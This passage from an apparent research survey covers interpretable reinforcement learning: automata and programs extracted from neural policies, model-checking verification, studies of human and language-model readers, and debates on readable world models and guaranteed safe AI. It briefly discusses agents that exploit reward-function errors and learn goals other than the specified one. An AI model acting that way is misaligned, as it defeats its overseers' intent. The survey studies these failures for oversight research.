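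In a test with known answers, networks learned to recognise strings of zeros and ones that follow a rule, such as having an even number of each digit, which an automaton can check with four states. For a network with 16 memory units, the method found a four-state automaton that classified all 100 test strings correctly, as the network did. For one with eight units, it found a 115-state automaton that classified 96% correctly. In this case, the slightly unfaithful automaton was also much harder to read.

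Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) added exact verification in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained recurrent networks on tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state and extracted automata with two methods. Alergia merges histories that lead to statistically similar behaviour, while the other method trains a second network with a fixed number of memory states. They then combined each automaton with the known model of its environment and used the model checker Storm to compute how well the automaton performed.

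In the largest environment, which had 520,000 states, the network reached its goal with an estimated probability of 0.61 in simulations, and the automata with a computed probability of 0.58. In all seven tasks, the better automaton came within about 5% of the network's result. The gap was larger in some tasks where one policy had to handle many variants of an environment. In one of these, it widened as the network improved. A version of the second network without the restriction to a few memory states performed about as well as the original, so the restriction caused the gap.

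These automata had between 3 and 20 memory states on average, but each needs a rule for every combination of memory state and observation. One task has 158,000 observations, so an automaton with three memory states could need 474,000 rules. Storm can handle that many, which is too many for a person to read. Storm's results apply to the automaton, which Hudák and colleagues propose to use instead of the network.

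### Programs that reproduce action sequences

One can also search for code that produces the same actions as a trained agent, instead of fitting a tree or an automaton. *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2023) does this for agents in grid worlds, using a program synthesis system called DreamCoder. The programs are written in a small language of Boolean operators, if-then rules and commands for reading cells. The system searches for programs that reproduce a sequence of the agent's actions, and adds useful pieces of these programs to the language. It starts with short sequences and moves on to longer ones because, as *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (2024) explains, short sequences are easier to imitate.

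The method reproduces parts of sequences rather than whole episodes, and a short part is weak evidence of the agent's rule. In the corridor, the last four actions are all "right". The program "always go right" would fail in cell 3, but it fits these four actions as well as "go right if the door is open" does.

### A program recovered from a network's internals

MIPS also uses the network's internal activations. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Opening the AI black box* for small recurrent networks that learn tasks on lists of numbers, such as keeping a running total. Their work provides an example of complete conversion into code, although these networks are not reinforcement learning agents.

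MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task without errors. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. Next, it looks for clusters among the hidden states. When a network adds two binary numbers, for example, its hidden states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. MIPS tabulates how the input moves the network from one cluster to another, searches for the shortest formula that fits the table, and inserts the formula into a Python loop.

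The resulting program adds binary numbers using the method children learn at school. The researchers used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the test data. The proof took manual work. It covers only the program, so it does not show whether the network also adds every pair correctly.

Simplifying the weights made the resulting programs much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced a program with five variables, starting values such as 198 and 483, and formulas that combine these variables. With the step, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

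MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. A current language model would probably solve more. MIPS failed on some tasks because noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted. On others, it failed because the networks stored information in continuous quantities that don't form clusters. Policies for robots probably do the same, since positions and speeds are continuous. The researchers had also excluded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, whereas trained agents usually make some mistakes.

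### Automata of language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model is far too big for MIPS, and its actions are often free text. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) learned automata from recordings of such an agent testing the security of 12 computer systems, with 20 runs on each. A language model sorted the agent's actions and the systems' replies into categories, merged similar categories and labelled every step. Alergia then turned the labelled sequences into a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability for each transition.

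One chain showed that after finding the information it needed, the agent used it immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. The full chains can be too large to read, so the researchers kept only the paths that lead to success, which reduced one chain from 57 states to 7. Another method reduced a chain from 41 states to 7, but it merged a step that mattered for success into a group of exploratory steps.

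The chains also helped weaker agents. A small language model succeeded in 1 of 60 runs alone (1.7%) and in 23 of 60 (38.3%) when software followed its progress through the chain and suggested one action at a time. This shows that the chains contain useful information about the tasks, but their accuracy as descriptions of the original agent is unclear because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't report how well they predict new runs. With only 20 recordings per system, the chains may also miss the agent's rarer behaviour.

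The chains describe the agent together with the system it is testing, so they may not apply to a different system. They also depend on the language model's labels, just as a symbolic world model depends on the network that processes its images. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to apply model checking to the chains and to test whether users understand them.

### Reading variables from a neural world model

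If the activations of an agent's neural world model contain quantities such as the ball's position, one could also try to write rules in terms of these quantities. Zhang's probes of IRIS and DIAMOND are a step in this direction, but the results are weaker than they first appear.

The near-perfect result for the paddle in Breakout reveals little about what the world models learned, because a probe on the raw pixels did about as well. The ball is a better test, because the pixel probe failed to find it. The probe on IRIS explained 58% of the variation in the ball's vertical position, and more flexible probes raised this only to 59%. DIAMOND's results were similar, at 57% and 63%. At 58%, the typical error is about 65% of the position's standard deviation (√0.42 ≈ 0.65). A rule for when the ball hits the paddle would be unreliable with errors that large. In Pong, which has a simpler screen,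 the probes explained at least 95% of the variation in the ball's position.

When Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along a probe's direction, larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. However, the experiment did not measure whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place, and a large shift in an unrelated direction might also change the predictions. The result is therefore only modest evidence that the network uses the probe's direction to represent the ball's position.

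Even perfect probes would reveal only the variables a researcher thinks to look for, not the rules that connect them. Zhang took the true positions from the game's memory and tested single frames, which may miss information the network builds up over time, such as the ball's speed.

### Checking the network itself

A small policy network can be checked without turning it into a program if a readable model of its environment is available. The tool COOL-MC starts in the environment's initial state, runs the network to get its action, and adds every state that could follow, then does the same for each new state until none are left. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the network meets a specification. For the corridor, this would take at most 21 runs of the network. The result applies to the network itself because COOL-MC runs it directly instead of using a program that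 imitates it.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used COOL-MC to check neural networks that had not been trained. Language models wrote the weights directly from a description of the task. The check works the same way for trained networks. In one task, a taxi with limited fuel has to complete two jobs. Until both are done, the specification forbids it from carrying a passenger while it has less than four units of fuel.

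The results show that a network's agreement with optimal actions can be a misleading guide to whether it meets the specification. One network met the specification with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. After the language model edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions, agreement rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the specification fell to 0. A further edit, guided by Storm's result, restored the probability to 1. Many states on the list never occur when the network is in control, so errors there don't affect whether it meets the specification, but one wrong action in a state that the taxi always reaches can violate it.

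An exact check still covers only the situations in its model. Six networks completed both jobs with probability 1 in a two-job model. When Gross checked them on a model with three jobs, four always completed all three and two never did. The faults in those two networks were in states after the second job. The two-job model doesn't include these states because its episodes end once the second job is done.

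The experiments were small. The largest environment had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, or about 1,600 weights for the taxi. Network size matters less for the check than for the language model that has to write the network as a program, since COOL-MC only runs the network once per reachable state. The main limit on the check is the number of states and transitions. Solvers that analyse the weights avoid listing every state, but are limited mainly by network size.

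COOL-MC as Gross used it also requires a network without memory, because the action must depend only on the current state. A recurrent network's hidden state would have to be added to the environment state, and the hidden state can take far too many values to list. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that current methods can't effectively verify recurrent policies. If the network works from camera images, the environment model would also have to generate the image for each state.

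Gross used existing environment models. A learned symbolic world model could replace them, so program analysis could also help with an agent that never uses that model. The guarantee would then depend on the learned model being accurate in every state the network can reach.

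## Studies of people and language models as readers of programs

Program analysis can prove facts about a program that nobody understands, but people still have to choose the specifications and judge what the proofs mean. Researchers often assume that a policy or world model is understandable because it is a tree, a list of rules or code. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) note that the usual evidence is a printed program that its authors call interpretable. They point out that a neural network is also a program, in a language for adding layers and nodes, so being a program can't be enough to make a policy interpretable. The size and speed measures used in distillation experiments don't show that people can understand a program either, because they involve no readers.

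### Tracing a decision by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. For each policy, participants predicted what the agent would do in five states. They finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable and usable.

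The researchers had made the network much simpler than a real one by reducing its weights to binary values and removing its activation functions, so that the calculation would be less frustrating. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it. The study compared ratings and times but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the faster answers were right.

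*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also measured accuracy. Its 34 participants read policies for driving a car in traffic, presented as a tree, as the same kind of tree written out in paragraphs, and as a neural network. Three times for each form, participants received the car's situation as a list of numbers and calculated the policy's two outputs, for acceleration and changing lanes, which gave six answers per form.

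People got significantly more answers right with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They also took less time with the tree and the paragraphs than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraphs did not differ significantly on any measure, so the advantage probably comes from the rules rather than the diagram. Seeing a picture of the traffic didn't help significantly. Practice didn't help either. Participants were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired or because the later questions were harder.

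These results support the narrow claim that people can work out a small tree's output more easily than a network's. On one branch of Paleja and colleagues' tree for landing a spacecraft, the main engine's thrust is 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. Like the coefficients in Verma and colleagues' racing policy, this formula is easy to calculate but hard to explain. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that people may find such continuous outputs hard to interpret.

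Someone could also trace every decision in a large program correctly without understanding what the program does overall. For example, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for a running robot had 9,757 nodes, but a balanced tree of that size needs only 12 or 13 tests per decision.

### A tree without meaningful names

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extracted decision trees from networks that play Atari games and asked 50 people to read one for Ms. Pac-Man. Participants inferred the tree's action in four states and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

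The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and none of them has a known meaning. In one worked example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can follow these steps without learning anything about the ghosts or pellets in the game.

Several details make the study hard to interpret. The feature values listed for the four questions cover only features 2, 4 and 12, although the printed tree starts by testing feature 13. Qian and colleagues based the questions on a tree cut to three levels, but the game scores they report are for the full tree. Participants read no other type of model, so the study can't show that trees are easier to follow. Trust ratings measure readers' confidence, which can be high even when the tree is wrong.

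Qian and colleagues also had a language model explain the tree's decisions. For the worked example, it repeated the three thresholds and called the state a "high-certainty scenario" for the agent because the network had chosen action 7 in 99.7% of the recorded states that reached the same leaf. That figure measures how uniform the network's choices were, not how certain it was. The explanation is fluent but adds no meaning to the features, a gap that Qian and colleagues list among their limitations.

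### Judging whether rules are right

An overseer usually wants to know whether a set of rules is safe, which is harder to judge than what the rules return in one state. *Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people make this harder judgment. The 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, were shown an agent's constraints in a grid-based capture-the-flag game. The constraints were written in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time. Participants judged whether the constraints would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task.

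The participants' average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve what they read, so they did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. The tendency to approve is a serious problem for oversight, because it makes reviewers miss the faults they are supposed to find.

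| Study | Readers | Material | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 15 | Policies for balancing a pole | Predict the action | Tree, rule list, simplified network |
| Paleja and colleagues | 34 | Driving policies | Calculate two outputs | Tree, text, network |
| Qian and colleagues | 50 | A policy for Ms. Pac-Man | Infer the action, rate trust | None |
| Siu, Leahy and Mann | 62 | Temporal logic specifications | Judge whether they are valid | Valid and invalid specifications |

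None of these studies tested a learned world model, which takes more work to interpret than a policy. A policy gives the agent's action directly. To predict the action from a world model, a reader has to compare whole sequences of actions, as the planner does. In the corridor, this means noticing that picking forever is worth more than walking to the goal. The reader also has to judge whether the rules match the real environment, and may have to notice that a rule is missing a condition.

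We don't know how often people would find a fault in a learned world model, or how quickly their performance would fall as programs grow from ten lines to the more than 4,000 in *PoE-World*'s model of Montezuma's Revenge. An experiment could plant faults in such programs and count how many faults people find and how many false alarms they raise. For comparison, a second group could get a neural world model that they can test by running it.

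### Describing a program and rebuilding it

Language models can read more code than people have time for, and they are much cheaper to test. Bashir and colleagues use them to measure how interpretable a program is. Their score, called LINT, takes three steps:

1. One language model reads the program and explains it in plain words. The instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line descriptions, and another language model checks for jargon.
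2. A separate language model receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program.
3. The researchers compare the behaviour of the two programs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

The system rebuilds each program five times and keeps the best result. The idea is that an understandable program should survive translation into ordinary language and back.

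To test the score, Bashir and colleagues used deliberately hard-to-read (obfuscated) programs. GPT-4 perfectly rebuilt ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting, but none of ten obfuscated programs for the same tasks. They also tested 20 computer-written policies for a strategy game, adding lines that don't change the policies' behaviour.

| Program | Same action as the original | Same match results as the original |
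|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the plain policy | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| Another policy from the set, chosen at random | 73.3% | 61.5% |

With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt policies were no closer to the originals than a randomly chosen policy was. Learned programs can also accumulate rules that do nothing, and dependency analysis would remove only some of them. For example, the extra line in one of the added snippets is harmless only because a single type of unit can harvest resources, which is a fact about the game rather than the code.

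An explanation can score high and still contain an important mistake. Suppose a language model explains the corridor's repaired reward function but leaves out that the key earns a reward only once. The function rebuilt from this explanation would agree with the original in 82 of 84 cases, for a score of 0.98, but a planner using it would keep picking up the key indefinitely.

It is also unclear how well the score predicts human understanding. Bashir and colleagues tested it on obfuscated programs but not against human readers, and they regard user studies as the gold standard. They warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner, and may struggle with a programming language that is unfamiliar to it but that its users know well. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4 and could probably rebuild programs that people find unreadable.

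### Questions with exact answers

An explanation of an agent's behaviour contains claims about its environment, such as that an action is risky or that a state is a dead end (one from which the agent can no longer reach its goal). Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested whether language models get such claims right. They described seven small environments in words and asked the models which action is best or worst in a given state, which of two states is safer, or whether a group of states contains a dead end. The model checker Storm computed the correct answers, so no person had to grade the replies.

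Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, scored 0.85 on average, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70. Random answers scored 0.51, and the very small Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43. The questions favoured difficult states, and on randomly chosen states Gemma 3 1B did about as well as guessing.

Scores varied widely between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and 0.98 on a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. Both puzzles may well have been in its training data. On a scheduling task with random delays it scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 for random answers. Questions about dead ends in a group of states, which would matter more to an overseer than most others, were the hardest type overall. Qwen3.5 did no better than guessing on these questions in the scheduling task and in a dam-control task.

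The results come from three open-weight models, and the strongest current models would probably do better. The models read descriptions rather than code, so the test measures how well they work out the consequences of rules, not how well they read programs. Gross and Spieker regard correct answers as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, since a language model could get every fact about an environment right and still misdescribe why an agent acted.

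### A coding agent that reads the environment's source code

A reader can also show understanding by acting on what it has read. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent using the language model GPT-6 Astra, the source code of an environment and asked it to write a policy. The agent read the transition and reward rules, wrote a policy as a program, tested it in up to 1,600 episodes and revised it. The finished policy ran without a language model and received the same observations as the policies it competed against.

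The agent's policies beat a standard model-free method in 15 of the 16 online tasks, which included StarCraft battles, coordination games, grid puzzles and simulated vehicles and robots. In DoorKey, where the task is to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the agent needed 1,789 environment steps to reach an 80% success rate, while DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer, needed 400,000. The difference was much smaller for a two-legged walking robot, where the agent needed 529,773 steps and PPO needed 633,333. DreamerV3 also reached higher final scores on both walking tasks.

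In other tasks, the agent had only recorded data and the source code, and could not try out its policies. Its policies had the best average scores on maze navigation and a simulated kitchen, but did worse than the best baselines on MuJoCo locomotion, which uses simulated running and walking robots (59.9 compared with 80.6), and on Adroit, where a robotic hand manipulates objects (17.4 compared with 34.8). A reader can't see directly from equations of motion which joint forces will keep a robot upright.

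Zhang and colleagues repeated the online experiment with an agent that had no source code, only task descriptions, interface documentation and feedback from its attempts. This comparison changes the interpretation of the main result.

| Tasks | Model-free method | Agent without source code | Agent with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four StarCraft battles, average win rate | 42.7% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
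| Four grid puzzles, average success rate | 28.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Lunar lander without wind, return | 228.4 | 291.4 | 289.6 |
| Two-legged walker on easy ground, return | 208.8 | 236.0 | 295.6 |

Access to the source code raised the average score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. Even without the source code, the agent had a higher average score than the model-free method in 15 of the 16 tasks. The main result is therefore mostly evidence that a strong coding agent can write good policies, and only weak evidence that reading the code helped. The benchmarks are public, so GPT-6 Astra may also have memorized their rules, or even their code, during training.

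Reading the source code made a clearer difference when experience was scarce. In one kitchen dataset with few complete demonstrations, policies written with source access finished all four chores in 92.3% of episodes, compared with 3.0% without it. The recorded rewards show that a chore is done but not which one. The agent used the completion rules in the code to identify the chore and sorted the recordings accordingly. In a grid world with four rooms, the agent learned from the code that each inner wall has exactly one opening. Its policy could then infer unobserved walls and needed 28.4 actions per episode instead of 34.4.

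The tests that best isolate reading gave the agent no feedback. On six instruction-following tasks, it wrote policies without demonstrations or trial runs, and all of them succeeded in every test episode. When the researchers changed how much of the grid was visible, the old DoorKey policies failed completely. The agent then revised them once using the source code, without any trial runs, and their success rate returned to 100%. The same kind of revision worked badly in some StarCraft battles. One policy still won 97.7% of battles when its units could see further, but only 71.3% after the agent revised it. Another revised policy, for a much larger battle, never won.

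In all these experiments, the code was the true environment rather than a learned world model, so the study shows what a language model can do with a correct program. If the program were wrong, a language model that reads code well might write a policy that exploits the error, as a planner does in the corridor, and an agent working only from the code would have no trial runs to reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between a model and its environment can make policies unreliable. An obvious next experiment is to give the agent learned programs with known errors and test whether it notices them.

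### Checking a language model's reading

If a language model explains a learned world model to a person, that person needs a way to check the explanation without reading the whole program. Explanations of programs are easier to check than explanations of neural networks, because a tool can verify or refute many claims about a program.

Suppose a language model reports that the corridor's agent can earn the key's reward only once. A person can ask it to restate the claim as a formal property, then run a model checker on that property. For the faulty program, the checker would return a counterexample in which the agent picks up the key a second time and is rewarded again. The person doesn't have to trust the language model's reasoning, but must check that the formal property matches the claim. Because people judged temporal logic so badly, showing them example runs that satisfy or violate the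 property alongside the formula would probably help.

LINT's rebuilding step would be stricter if equivalence checking replaced the comparison on sampled inputs. This would catch the explanation that omitted "only once". A difference may also come from a mistake the second language model made in the reconstruction, so it shows where to look but not whether the explanation was wrong.

Researchers can also plant faults in copies of the program to estimate how often a language model misses them. If the language model finds all 20 independently planted faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Real faults may be harder to find, particularly those that come from a rule with no examples in the training data.

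Checking claims one by one doesn't reveal what an explanation leaves out. If a language model never mentions a second pick, there is no claim about it to check. A person can reduce this risk by setting the questions in advance. For example, they can ask of every line that returns a positive reward whether the agent can collect that reward repeatedly. The corridor's reward function has two such lines, and a model checker can be used to check both answers.

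## Arguments over whether the approach can scale to powerful agents

The learned programs in these experiments describe games, grid worlds and simple machines. An agent working in the open world would need to model far more, including people, companies and other software. Nobody has built a readable model of that kind, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites about AI safety.

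### What a variable's name proves

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, extended this doubt to models built from logic, probability or causes. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. The diagram's mathematics doesn't use the words that make it look easy to understand. It would make the same predictions if the variables were named with random strings, and with other names it could describe how exercise and room temperature affect someone's sleep.

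Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world, and that a part's name is no evidence of this correspondence. He concludes that checking whether a node called "tree" reliably represents trees is as hard as checking what a neuron represents. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because people don't assume they understand an unlabelled neuron.

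The experiments support the premise that a symbol's name does not guarantee what it represents. In Lehrach and colleagues' hardest card games, a variable called `opponent_hand` could hold anything that fitted the observations. In Andreoni and colleagues' system, the rules for lava protect the agent only if the encoder recognises lava. Checking that it does requires tests on labelled images, the same kind of test that a probe on a neural network needs.

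Program analysis can answer some important questions without solving Wentworth's problem, so the premise about interpretation is too narrow. If we replaced every variable name in the corridor program with a random string, a tool could still find that the agent can collect reward forever, because that specification involves only states and rewards. Equivalence checking doesn't need names either. But to check "door open implies key held", someone would first have to identify the door and the key. A tool could check a neural model of the corridor by running all 84 cases, but in a larger environment it would have to reason about the weights, which quickly becomes slow.

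A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly argued that if researchers found a neural network running a known inference algorithm on a large web of probabilities, they would consider it great progress, even if they couldn't tell what most of the web represented. Someone who builds the web directly knows this structure from the start.

### Large programs that people can read

In another reply to Wentworth, a commenter cited existing large symbolic models, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (which models how light forms an image), and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Perhaps no single person fully understands any of them, but the commenter considers them far more interpretable and useful than learned neural models.

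A further comment on the post objected, though, that the comparison is unfair because people wrote these programs by hand. Hand-written models can't solve the problems that deep learning solves, so the fair comparison is with a learned symbolic model. Game engines also consist mainly of general rules for things like motion and light, while each game's developers supply the objects and the story. A model for a general-purpose agent would have to contain that content too.

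Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the title of Wentworth's post goes too far but the worry behind it is justified. In a comment on the post, he compares a probabilistic program that needs M unlabelled parameters for a task with a neural network that needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program may still be easier to interpret in some technical sense, but nobody can interpret either one. Byrnes expects a model sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to be in the second range.

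Byrnes accepts that a program that models handwritten characters can be readable, but he doubts that a powerful agent's world model would be, because of how much it would have to contain. It would include the fact that tyres are usually black, the rule against wearing white after Labor Day, and a sense of when to try a particular inequality in a mathematical proof. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the handwriting program.

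Someone who reads 100 lines of code an hour for 2,000 hours a year would take 5,000 years to read a billion lines. Dependency analysis could reduce the reading by finding the part of the program relevant to each question, but that part will be small only if the program's parts are largely independent. Even in the corridor, every variable can affect some later reward.

The experiments offer evidence on Byrnes's argument only for small models. *PoE-World*'s model of Montezuma's Revenge has thousands of lines and interacting weights, which suggests that learned programs can become hard to follow long before they approach general intelligence, although a different design might have been clearer. Nobody has measured how readability changes as a learned world model grows a thousandfold, so Byrnes's premise about AGI is still a prediction.

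### From a readable model to an aligned agent

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, argued that if people could read a powerful AI's world model, which Byrnes disputes, they could align the AI (make it pursue what people intend) even if its plans and values remained hidden. People care about abstract things, such as whether someone is well, that no sensor measures directly. Designers who can refer only to sensor readings have to use a proxy, which the AI may learn to exploit. If they could find the concept of wellbeing in the world model, they could use it to define a goal and build a new agent to pursue that goal.

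For this to work, the model must contain the relevant concepts in a form that people recognise. Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so that different learners converge on them. The new agent must also pursue the goal its designers defined.

Critics objected that the argument leaves out motivation, since two agents with the same concepts but different purposes will behave differently. Ruthenis agrees that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make an agent want paperclips, but claims that a readable model would let designers specify a better target.

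This reply doesn't solve the problem of making an agent pursue the target. The CoinRun agents showed that a network can learn a different goal from the one its reward specifies. A planner that uses the specified reward function directly avoids this problem but exploits any mistake in that function, as in the corridor. The experiments are therefore evidence that a readable world model is not enough. None of them tested the more ambitious step of taking a concept that a model formed by itself and making it another agent's goal.

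### A world model without an agent

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025), a later plan by Ruthenis, avoids the problem of motivation by leaving out the agent. It proposes a process that produces a powerful world model in a symbolic language. People would use the model as a source of knowledge, which might help them work out how to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence. Ruthenis expects reading the model to be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which would be hard, although people know how to do both.

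The argument that such a model exists starts from the observation that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet understand economies and living bodies by breaking them into parts. Ruthenis infers that the world has a layered structure in which each step is simple once the previous ones are known. The shortest description of a large and varied dataset would use this structure, because it would state each shared pattern only once. If we measure length in a language people can read, such as Python, the shortest description should also be readable. Writing it as a large neural network would make it longer, since every weight adds to the length.

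The corridor shows a weakness in this argument. Its faulty reward function fits all the training data and is shorter than the correct one, so a search for the shortest description would choose the faulty version.

A few examples of a second pick might not change this. The missing text, ` and not has_key`, has 16 characters, or 128 bits at eight bits per character. In a record of a million steps, identifying one step as an exception takes about 20 bits. Six exceptions can therefore be listed in 120 bits, so adding the rule shortens the description only if there are at least seven. A more compact encoding of the rule would lower this number, but compression will still tend to treat very rare rules as noise, and these are often the rules that matter for safety. Ruthenis also expects some trouble with "code-golfing", making programs as short as possible at the expense of clarity.

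Several commenters on Ruthenis's agenda raised other objections:

- **A good model needs an agent.** There are endless facts to learn about the wrinkles in shirts alone, and a learner without wants has no reason to study one thing rather than another. Ruthenis replies that people can choose the training data, and that a model can store general concepts and combine them when someone asks.
- **A powerful predictor can't be simple.** A theorem by Shane Legg from 2006 shows that predicting complex sequences takes a complex program. Ruthenis replies that Wikipedia is also too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can find and understand the article they need.
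- **Someone will add an agent.** Developers quickly combined language models with reinforcement learning, and they could do the same with a powerful world model. Ruthenis plans to share the sensitive parts only with trusted people, which the commenter considered a fragile safeguard.
- **The plan requires a revolution in program synthesis.** Ruthenis replies that new methods can bypass an old difficulty, as cars made it unnecessary to breed faster horses.

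The symbolic learning experiments provide little evidence about the hardest part of the plan, discovering the right variables in raw data, because people or tools supplied the objects and their names in most of those experiments. Ruthenis hopes to solve the problem in three to five years, and describes one of its three parts, assembling suitable datasets automatically, as almost unexplored.

### Guaranteed safe AI

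A more widely supported proposal gives the readable model to a checker instead of the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows how reliably an AI system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier checks what the agent does or proposes to do, so the agent can remain a black box and doesn't have to use the readable model. Gross's checks of neural policies in known environments work similarly.

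Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
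| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

One proposal is to have language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit. Its proponents expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in a million. The bound ε must also hold in the situations the agent reaches, and Aguilar Martín's games show that a planner can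 reach a model's errors far more often than random play does.

They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans, that would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is a good reply to the claim that accurate models can't exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would be an AGI.

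Their remedy is to list what people might do without predicting which they will do. Suppose the corridor has a caretaker who may lock or unlock the door at any time. A checker could still prove that the agent never leaves the corridor, but not that it reaches the goal, because the caretaker might keep the door locked forever. The model stays readable and true, but it supports fewer guarantees.

Physics alone wouldn't provide the missing information. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws without observations.

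Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Engineers routinely formalise requirements like "the car never hits an obstacle" for controllers, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is hard to formalise because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would mean extracting its beliefs from a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using simpler proxies where possible, which brings back the risk that an agent will exploit the difference between the proxy and what was intended.

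The experiments show that combining a model, a specification and a verifier works when the physics is simple and the specification is short, as in Fulton and Platzer's driving simulations. None of the experiments used a learned model of human society or a formal definition of harm. In one study, readers correctly judged fewer than half of a set of temporal logic specifications, which suggests that human review could be a weak point even for properties much simpler than harm.

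### What ARIA's programme has done since

Dalrymple later led a programme on this approach at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to develop AI that could do useful work with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and transport. Success was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

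In November 2025, ARIA dropped the programme's plan to train specialised AI systems. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser.

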